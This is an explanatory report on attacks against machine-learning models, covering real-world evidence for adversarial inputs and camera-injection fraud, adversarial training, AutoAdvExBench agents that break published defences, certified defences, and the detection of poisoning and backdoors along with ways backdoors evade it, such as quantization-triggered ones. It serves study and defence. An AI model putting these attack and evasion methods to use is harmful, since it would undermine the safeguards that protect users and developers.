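In 5G, averaging a phone's channel reports over time would reduce the effect of an occasional false report, but it wouldn't remove a constant error, such as the unchanging false measurements in the FGGM attack. To correct a constant error, the station would need evidence the attacker couldn't falsify.

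## Do real attackers use these methods?

Criminals do try to fool AI models, but in the cases described below they used simpler methods than the optimised perturbations researchers study. For example, they blurred logos or replaced a camera's video with their own. There is even less evidence that criminals poison training data. But a lack of reports is hard to interpret, because victims may not notice or disclose an attack.

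### Simple tricks against a phishing detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument for scepticism, which is that real attackers get by with simple tactics, so companies haven't made defences against adversarial inputs a priority.

Researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial inputs. They then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing websites, which imitate a real company's pages to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in its training data.

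The researchers also published screenshots of 100 pages that they considered evasive. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE still updates, includes these pages as a case. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, lists the tricks. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 times), blurring its logo (23) and cropping it (20). The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages presumably used more than one. According to MITRE, the altered logos fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages.

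Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers that mix learned models with other code. The first layers block bulk attempts, such as repeated queries, and few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The filter also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not find out which change worked, or even that a model was involved.

Their third example is a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the subject rather than on attack algorithms. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-place method, but research papers usually measure only the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security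 conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three reported any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

### Attacks this evidence could miss

Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They looked at pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so their sample would have missed any attack that made it classify a page as harmless with high confidence. The data also came from a single company's product and are now more than four years old.

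It's also hard to tell how someone produced an altered input. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best, without computing a gradient. They expect such an attack to otherwise work much like their own. So real attackers may search systematically for adversarial inputs even if they never compute gradients.

Some incidents may be known only to a small group. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors share anonymised reports of attacks on AI systems. The scheme may encourage companies to report incidents they would never publish, but it leaves outsiders with an incomplete record.

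Later papers can make the sceptical view look better supported than it is. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, write that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. They cite the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. But they add that outsiders normally can't query an intrusion detector or see its parameters, which is a good reason to expect few such attacks.

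### What access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Respondents each described what outsiders could access in one of their projects, and the paper compares their answers with what published attacks require.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Systems that allow it (percent) |
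|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model and a way to submit inputs | 4.1 |
| Black-box evasion | A way to submit inputs, without the model | 34.6 |
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6 |
| Backdoor | The training data and a way to submit inputs | 4.7 |

The percentages are shares of all 271 participants, including those who skipped the relevant questions, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

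Most black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 percent of participants reported a query limit in that range. About 16 percent allowed fewer than 100 queries, which would stop many published attacks, and about the same share set no limit.

Participants may be more exposed to poisoning than the low figures suggest. Nearly half (48.1 percent) fine-tuned models made by someone else, which could already have been poisoned. A company that does this may truthfully answer that outsiders can't access its model, even though an attacker can download the one it started from. Poison could also enter through public data, because many participants whose finished training set was closed to outsiders had taken part of it from public sources.

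The researchers recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts, mostly in Europe and North America. The answers cover only the routes that participants knew about.

These figures describe opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Grosse and colleagues cite their own earlier survey, in which practitioners reported few incidents overall, but these included real cases of both poisoning and evasion. The researchers suggest that limited access may partly explain the low number.

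Concern in industry was low too. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites a 2020 study of 28 companies in 11 industries. Only 6 of the companies were ready to assign staff to making models robust. That could mean the companies had seen few attacks, or that they weren't looking for them.

### Crimes, tests and demonstrations

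MITRE labels each case in its catalogue as an "Incident" or an "Exercise", but the labels don't always show whether anyone suffered harm. For example, MITRE classes ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals for opening accounts under false identities, as an incident but names no victim. The table therefore sorts a selection of cases by what happened.

| Type | Case | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal incident | Chinese tax system, from 2018 | Generated video replaced the camera's feed |
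| Criminal incident | Phishing websites, 2022 | Simple changes to company logos |
| Criminal incident | Models on the sharing site Hugging Face, 2025 | Malware hidden in the model files |
| Test by researchers | Microsoft Azure service | Inputs optimised using the target model and its data |
| Test by researchers | Commercial face identification service | A physical attack meant to produce a chosen wrong identity |
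| Test by researchers | Face check on mobile phones, 2024 | Face-swapped video replaced the camera's feed |
| Demonstration without a victim | Ten web-scale datasets | Control of web addresses from which developers download data |
| Demonstration without a victim | Exposed stores of packaged software, 2023 | Access that would have let an attacker replace the models inside |
| Demonstration without a victim | ProKYC, 2024 | Forged identity documents and matching selfie videos |

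The attackers in the Azure case, the clearest use of the white-box method, were a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes how they optimised their inputs offline, checked them against the live service, and then used them successfully. MITRE's own red team carried out the physical attack on face identification recorded in PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*.

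Researchers at the security firm Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores exposed to the internet by configuration mistakes. According to MITRE, the stores held more than 1,000 different AI models, and about 70 percent of the stores allowed outsiders to write to them. Someone might easily have tampered with a finished model, but the researchers did not show that anyone had.

### Replacing the camera's video

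The most costly crime in the table is the tax fraud. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that two people in China got into a local government's tax system, created a shell company, and sent invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million.

The system used face recognition to check who was issuing invoices. The attackers obtained photos of other people and turned them into videos in which the faces moved as the check required. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes how an app posing as the phone's camera then passed the video to the face check, a technique called camera injection.

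MITRE calls this an "adversarial attack", but it works differently from the attacks on face recognition described earlier:

Perturbation: input = x + δ

Injection: input = v

The first is the familiar limited change to a real picture of the attacker. In the second, v is a whole video that the attacker chooses, with no original picture to preserve and no limit on the change.

The face matcher may also be working correctly. The video shows the victim's face, so its embedding should be close to the victim's stored one, and even a matcher trained to resist small perturbations would accept the video. The liveness check wrongly accepts a generated video as a live person, but injected video is unusually hard to detect. It has none of the visible edges or reflections that a printed photo or phone screen can leave when held up to a camera. The underlying fault is that the program treats the pictures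 it receives as coming from the camera.

The method still worked in 2024, when a team at iProov, which sells face verification, used face-swapped video to get through a face check on mobile phones, including its liveness checks. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that this took place in a test environment. The result shows that the attack is possible, but not how often criminals succeed with it.

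### Whether attackers have easier options

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. Only the tax fraud was a clear theft of money, and they argue that the tax office could have prevented much of it without a better model, for instance by requiring fingerprints or by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys.

Most of the other cases were research projects or weaknesses that someone had reported to the company. One was a hat with a printed patch that confuses face recognition. Raff and colleagues note that the patch worked much less well on other models, and that wearing it might attract extra attention. In another, researchers copied a spam filter made by the company Proofpoint and used the copy to design messages that evaded the original. They hadn't attacked the other parts of Proofpoint's system, which could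 still catch the messages.

Raff and colleagues argue more broadly that anyone with enough access for a white-box attack usually has an easier way to do the same harm. An intruder who can secretly alter a medical scan could probably alter the patient's record instead, and a malware author can disguise a program with widely available "packing" tools. They conclude that most companies don't need specially hardened models, though they expect adversarial attacks to become more attractive as other weaknesses are fixed.

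Raff and colleagues make exceptions for models that attackers have already stolen and for models inside products that customers can take apart. The antivirus program Cylance is an example of the second. Researchers extracted a list that the program used to avoid false alarms and added text from it to malicious files, which the program then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case.

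The Gmail study by Nasr and colleagues shows how an optimised attack could be the easiest option, because misleading Magika, a public model, could keep a malicious PDF away from the scanner built to catch it. This fits the exceptions that Raff and colleagues allow, but suggests that those exceptions extend beyond stolen models and products sold to customers. Any company that uses a public model in a similar role could have the same problem.

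The attack still has to be worth the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the effort goes into building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, rather than into the optimisation. That effort would be easier to justify for an attacker who sends millions of emails than for someone trying to get through one office door.

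### Poisoning outside the laboratory

None of the cases above is a criminal poisoning of a deployed perception model, such as a face recognition system, or of a model that allocates 5G capacity. Raff and colleagues looked for real cases of poisoning by attackers with black-box or grey-box knowledge and found none. They list two cases under white-box poisoning, the patterned hat and a face recognition company's accidental exposure of its code and training data, but neither involved poisoned data.

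Raff and colleagues' selection rules also excluded some candidates. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early version of MITRE's list, includes two cases labelled as poisoning. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations and began posting racist messages after users taught it to. Raff and colleagues left Tay out because people had done this by hand, without an attack algorithm. It was still poisoning by the definition used here, and Tay was in public use, though it wasn't a perception model. The other case, an attack on the file-scanning service VirusTotal, isn't among their eight either.

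The 2025 incident on Hugging Face involved ordinary malware inside model files, not data poisoning or adversarial inputs, and the malware would work the same way whatever the models had learned. MITRE reports that the files contained code that gave an attacker control of the victim's computer when someone loaded them. The attackers had deliberately damaged the files so that this code ran before loading failed, and the damage also kept the site's scanner from flagging them.

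These cases are only a selection, so a criminal poisoning of a perception model in 2025 or 2026 may have been reported elsewhere. Such an attack may also have gone unnoticed, particularly if it involved a backdoor.

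## How well can a model be trained to resist altered inputs?

Developers can make a model much harder to fool by attacking it throughout training and teaching it the right answers for the altered inputs. But progress has been slow. On the most studied benchmark, which uses tiny pictures and allows only faint changes, the best model still gets about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong.

### Training on attacked pictures

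Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the developer's. Mądry and colleagues wrote it like this in 2017:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier. The outer part is ordinary training, but on altered pictures.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and ships. In each training step, the program takes one or two thousand pictures and makes a small random change to each. It then attacks them with ten steps of projected gradient descent, moving each colour value by 2/255 at a time and keeping it within 8/255 of the original (eight levels in an ordinary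 image file). Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss.

The basic method trains the model to reduce its loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Bartoldson and colleagues used a variant that also counts the unaltered pictures, to balance accuracy on both. The next training step creates new perturbations against the updated model, so the model can't succeed just by memorising one set.

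### What the training costs

The ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust models also benefit from far more data than the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, so the team added 300 million from an image generator.

Some training methods save computation by using one attack step instead of ten. *SORA* (2026) describes one such method, which did at least as well as other fast methods in every setting tested. But on pictures from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of web photos, a small network trained with it correctly classified 57.26 percent of unaltered pictures and only 18.56 percent of attacked ones.

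Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the earlier linear model example, an attacker lowered a picture's score from 0.6 to −0.4 by slightly changing 10,000 pixels. Suppose adversarial training leaves the model using only the 1,000 most informative pixels, and the same picture now scores 0.3. With a tenth as many pixels to change, the attacker can lower the score by only 0.1, so the answer stays "yes". But the ignored pixels supplied half of the original score, and without them some ordinary pictures that used to score just above zero may now score below it.

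*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained models by comparing their accuracy with published figures for similar models without such training. Among models that had a published figure for exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources with different training methods. Still, a photo service that lost eight points would make eight more mistakes per hundred photos, nearly all on photos that nobody had attacked.

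The third drawback is that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. With Magika, for example, an attacker could get around the protection by changing more bytes. Researchers also limit small changes to pictures in more than one way. The 8/255 limit applies to each colour value separately. Another common limit applies to the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a length limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range, which the 8/255 limit forbids. But the length limit doesn't let the attacker change every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, because that perturbation has a length of about 1.74. A model trained for one limit therefore needs a separate test for the other.

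### The best scores so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its main figure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the stated limit. If someone has found a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard lists that result too.

The table gives leading results in percent. The ImageNet row comes from Bunzel's tables. MeanSparse is a step that developers can add to a finished model.

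| Benchmark and limit | Model | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best model without MeanSparse | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | The same model with MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
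| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L network with MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 | – |

The best dependable figure for CIFAR-10 is therefore still 73.71 percent, from 2024. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, and no higher figure seems to have appeared elsewhere. Progress was faster before 2024. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 45.8 percent of images correctly at the same limit, against a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

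More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of various sizes on datasets of various sizes and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90 percent accuracy on altered inputs, which is also roughly their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

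Some of the remaining error comes from the attacked pictures themselves. The researchers looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test pictures that their best model got wrong. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed a person what the label said, and some clearly showed something else. Without those pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49 percent. The figure of 727 is approximate because the only judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4.

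### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked strong when published but failed soon afterwards. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They most commonly failed because they hid the gradient from the attacker without removing the model's errors.

If a program rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten before passing a picture to the model, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears. The gradient is then zero, so it doesn't show an attacker how to change the picture. Pictures that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, then testing the result on the real program. If a defence relies on random changes instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

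Distillation, which Chiejina and colleagues used to protect their O-RAN detectors, is the classic example of a defense that failed against new attacks. Papernot and colleagues reported in 2015 that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95 percent to less than 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded 100 percent of the time, with or without distillation. Training at a high temperature had made the network's scores so extreme at normal temperature that the gradients used by earlier attacks almost vanished. The new attacks used a different loss that kept the gradients usable.

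MeanSparse is a recent and much milder case. It removes small variations in a model's internal features, on the theory that these matter little for ordinary images but carry much of the perturbation. This also blocks the gradient wherever a feature is close to its average. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. An adaptive attack that used a smooth substitute for the blocked step reduced it to 73.10 percent, slightly below the model without MeanSparse. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the apparent gain of about two points also disappeared under adaptive attack.

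Both times, the models kept the protection from adversarial training, so they are still fairly robust. But the result casts doubt on the ImageNet record, which also uses MeanSparse and which Bunzel reports only under AutoAttack. The same network scored 59.56 percent without MeanSparse, and that is the safer figure to quote.

### AI agents that write the attacks

Adaptive attacks have been scarce partly because each one took an expert's time. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can build them. It contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as simple exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered pictures that stay within a given perturbation limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

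In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on the original code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 of them running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. The agent therefore failed on most defences because of awkward code, before it began the attack itself. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions which that version didn't have. Each attempt on a defence cost about $0.50 to $3.75, depending on the model.

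The conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), came a few months later and reported better results. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the original defences, and all the agents together broke 37 percent of them and 87 percent of the exercises. The models might have seen published attacks on some of these defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper didn't help much in the first version. The team also warns that it may not have run every defence at its best settings.

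These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at working with messy code, so 37 percent probably understates what agents can do today. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Developers can also use such agents to test a defence before relying on it.

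### Guarantees that no later attack can break

A mathematical guarantee avoids this cycle of defence and attack. The most widely used way to get one for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The method adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer.

This works because a small perturbation hardly changes the mix of noisy copies. If a clear majority votes for one answer, no small perturbation can shift enough votes to overturn it. The guaranteed radius is:

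R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the winning answer's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. No perturbation shorter than R can change the answer.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5, with colour values from 0 to 1, and 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photo come out as "dog". Allowing for chance, the program can be 99.9 percent confident that the true share is at least 90 percent, which leaves at most 10 percent for any other answer. Then:

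R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64

In a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation of length 0.64 could change every colour value by almost three levels out of 255. In a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, it could change every value by less than half a level, because the same length is spread over 49 times as many values. Even for a CIFAR-10 picture, 0.64 is well short of the length of 1.74 needed to cover all changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

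More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but also makes the model less accurate. In the 2019 paper, the best smoothed model was guaranteed to answer correctly on 49 percent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. The voting also takes a lot of computation. A photo app on a customer's phone would struggle to run its model 10,000 times on every picture.

Stickers and other patches need a different guarantee because they change a few pixels a lot. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), masks different parts of a picture so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, then compares the model's answers. On ImageNet, it got 83.9 percent of unaltered pictures right and guaranteed the right answer for 62.1 percent of pictures, wherever an attacker put a square patch covering 2 percent of the picture.

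### Vision-language models

Some software now interprets images with a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. These models are far more capable than the networks on RobustBench, but published attacks still mislead them. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3.5 family and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The researchers used the companies' ordinary browser interfaces, so the perturbation survived any processing those products apply to uploaded pictures. The examples are all successful attacks, so they don't indicate how often the attack works.

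Earlier models did badly in larger tests. A 2025 paper, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reports attack success rates above 90 percent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, according to *SGHA-Attack* (2026).

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model that processes them. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks only the encoder. This takes much less memory and time than computing gradients through the whole model, and it still worked well on several models. If a product combines a public encoder with a private language model, an attacker may need only the public encoder.

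Adversarial training would require a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 10²¹ calculations to reach 73.71 percent accuracy on altered pictures 32 pixels wide, and they worry that the approach may be impractical for large general-purpose models.

### Changes outside the tested limit

A robustness score can understate how well a deployed model resists attack, because the attacker in the test knows the model completely. An attacker who has to rely on a substitute model may succeed much less often, as Mądry and colleagues found with the network they trained to resist altered inputs.

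But the score also depends on limiting each pixel change to 8/255, and real attackers have no reason to respect that limit. The black grids in the 2025 face recognition competition changed some pixels far more, and so does a sticker or a pair of patterned glasses. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, warns that a model can do well on average across several types of attack and still do worse than random guessing on the hardest one.

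In a pipeline, even a change within the limit may grow before it reaches the model. If a faint perturbation makes a face detector misplace the eyes, the alignment code will tilt or shift the whole face. The embedding model then receives a picture in which many pixels differ by much more than eight levels, and neither its robust accuracy nor its smoothing guarantee applies to a change that large.

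The assumption that an attacker makes only small changes also fits some 5G inputs poorly, because nobody looks at a phone's channel report. A phone controlled by an attacker can send any value the reporting format allows, however far it is from the truth.

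## How can poisoned data and hidden backdoors be found or contained?

Developers can look for poisoned data before training, limit how much any one example affects the model, or test the finished model for a backdoor. The filters and tests work best on the kinds of poison their designers expected, and later attacks often get past them. One training method comes with a guarantee, but on colour photos the guarantee covers only a handful of poisoned examples.

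### Records, hashes and filters

The most complete official advice on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It advises developers to record where their data came from and to log every later change, signed by whoever made it, in a ledger from which nobody can delete entries. Even cropping a picture requires a new entry if the crop is saved permanently. Developers should also store cryptographic hashes of their files.

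Hashes would reveal a picture swapped at a lapsed web address, but not one already poisoned when the dataset's makers computed its hash. Signatures can't stop a dishonest labeller, but they let the developer find everything that person changed.

For models trained elsewhere, the agencies suggest asking the supplier to certify that its data contained nothing known to be compromised. A supplier that had missed a backdoor could still honestly sign that.

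One early way to filter training data, which NIST (2025) describes, is to leave out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This can catch poison meant to make a model generally worse. But Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that it can't catch a backdoor unless some test pictures contain the trigger.

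They also tried sorting raw pictures of handwritten digits into two groups per label, hoping the poisoned ones would end up together. When 10 percent of the pictures were poisoned, this sorted only 58.6 percent of all the pictures correctly, even though every poisoned picture had the same mark in the corner.

Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, used a more capable filter for face photos. They prompted five commercial vision-language models to check each picture for anything suspicious, and flagged the picture if at least three detected something. This method caught every poisoned picture in samples from two face datasets, but it also flagged 1.2 percent of clean pictures in one and 5.6 percent in the other.

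The two samples had 100 pictures each, and the percentages imply that only 27 of the 200 were poisoned. The prompt also told the models to look for stickers, patches, lipstick and blush, and the triggers were patches and makeup. At the same false alarm rates, the models would flag between 7,000 and 33,000 clean pictures in the dataset of 600,000 video frames described earlier, where 57 poisoned pictures were enough for a backdoor.

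Wahida and colleagues also report repairing every poisoned picture, but this result means little because their method changes each picture until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the correct name. A developer with such a classifier wouldn't need to repair the poisoned data, and the method can't be used for a face check at a door, where the correct name isn't known in advance.

### Splitting the data and voting

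In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) accept that some poisoned data will get through, and they limit its effect. Their method divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the models' most common answer.

Levine and Feizi use a hash function to assign each example to a part. For pictures, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. The result depends only on the example itself, so an attacker can't move other people's examples to different parts by adding new ones. They also fix the order of the data and the random choices made in training, so that the same part always produces the same model.

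An inserted example therefore affects one part, one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the answer can't change as long as the number of inserted or deleted examples is no more than:

(v₁ − v₂) / 2, rounded down

(If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller.)

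Suppose 15 models vote 11 to 4. The formula gives 3.5, which rounds down to 3. Three inserted examples can change at most three votes, so the original answer would still win 8 to 7. A fourth could reverse the result. A unanimous vote of 15 to 0 tolerates only seven insertions. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the 11 to 4 vote is safe against only one alteration.

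The guarantee holds for any poison, however it is made, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it extends to backdoors. The extension assumes that the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoning. If a pair of sunglasses already confuses models trained on clean data, the vote doesn't protect against them.

Using more models allows a larger gap between winner and runner-up, but each model gets less training data. The table shows both effects, and its last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test pictures are guaranteed to withstand.

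| Training data | Models | Accuracy without poison (percent) | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.85 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.36 | 509 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.20 | 20 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 55.90 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 55.65 | 5 |

With 250 models, each one learns from about 200 CIFAR-10 pictures and is right only 35 percent of the time by itself.

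The method works much better if the attacker can change labels but not pictures, as a dishonest labeller might. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89 percent, and the predictions for half of the test pictures withstood 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. Further gains from this approach may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if an unproven conjecture holds, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the models that need the least data to learn.

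### The Málaga test for mobile networks

Researchers led by the University of Málaga tested this defence in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. Their intended application was O-RAN controllers, but they used CIFAR-10 images instead of network measurements so that their results could be compared with other research.

The researchers chose 15 parts because more parts reduced accuracy too much. With 15 parts, accuracy stayed around 80 percent as the poisoned share rose from 5 to 40 percent. They also measured targeted errors, which are pictures from the attacked class that a model classifies correctly after clean training but incorrectly after poisoning. The targeted error rate stayed below 1 percent until the poisoned share passed 15 percent, then rose to 28 percent at a poisoned share of 40 percent.

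None of this protection comes from the guarantee, which covers at most seven insertions with 15 models. The lowest share of poison, five percent of 50,000 pictures, is 2,500 pictures, so all 15 models learn from some of it. The vote may still help because splitting the data leaves each model with only about 170 poisoned pictures at that share. If a backdoor needs a minimum number of examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the attacker has to reach that number in most of the parts.

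The researchers calculated energy use from running time and power. Using 500 parts took over 200 watt-hours more than using 15, and accuracy was only about 50 percent. They describe this as an increase of over 10 percent, which would put the 15-part version at roughly 2 kilowatt-hours. The amount of poison made no clear difference. Both versions use the defence, so the comparison doesn't show how much more energy it takes than training one ordinary model. The researchers also didn't test whether 15 models could vote quickly enough for an O-RAN controller, and they note that few defences are fast enough.

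### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A developer who downloads a finished model can't filter its training data but can look for signs of a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known method, which requires the model and some correctly labelled clean images.

The method relies on a backdoor being a shortcut. Turning pictures of many different people into "Alice" normally takes a large change, but if a small sticker triggers a backdoor for Alice, a small change is enough. For each label y, Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest pattern that turns almost any picture into y:

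x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

min over m and Δ of the average, over clean pictures x, of L(θ, x′, y) + λ|m|

The mask m sets how strongly the pattern Δ covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The sum of the mask's values, |m|, measures the size of the pattern. The program adjusts λ so that the pattern stays small but still works on more than 99 percent of the pictures.

After repeating this for every label, the program checks whether one pattern is unusually small. Suppose a model has seven labels and the patterns have sizes 20, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 90, and the sizes differ from it by 70, 20, 10, 0, 10, 20 and 30. The median of those differences is 20, which the program multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, giving 29.7. The smallest pattern's anomaly index is 70 / 29.7, or about 2.4. An index above 2 counts as suspicious,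 so the program flags the first label.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored models, four of them for face recognition, and on clean versions of the same models. Every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. But in the face model with 1,283 names, the method flagged 23 wrong names along with the backdoor's actual target. Checking all the names took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unlikely names early.

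### How later attacks get past the search

Some of the search's weaknesses were clear from the start. It missed triggers that covered more than about a fifth of a traffic sign picture, because the pattern it found was no longer unusually small. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign labels had backdoors, since small patterns were then common. Finding a backdoor that works only on pictures from one class requires a separate search for every pair of labels.

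Later attacks evade searches that assume the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, explain that such searches fail when the trigger is a change in the picture's overall style. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a backdoored model with an anomaly index of 0.81, lower than a clean model's 1.32. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that poison aimed at one particular picture leaves no trigger to find.

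A backdoor can also be inactive when the developer tests for it. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes one that becomes active only after a developer converts the model to less precise numbers, a common way to make models smaller and faster. In four test set-ups, Neural Cleanse generally found no backdoor in the original models but flagged the converted ones. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision encoder that becomes active after fine-tuning. Developers should therefore test the version they will use as well as the one they downloaded.

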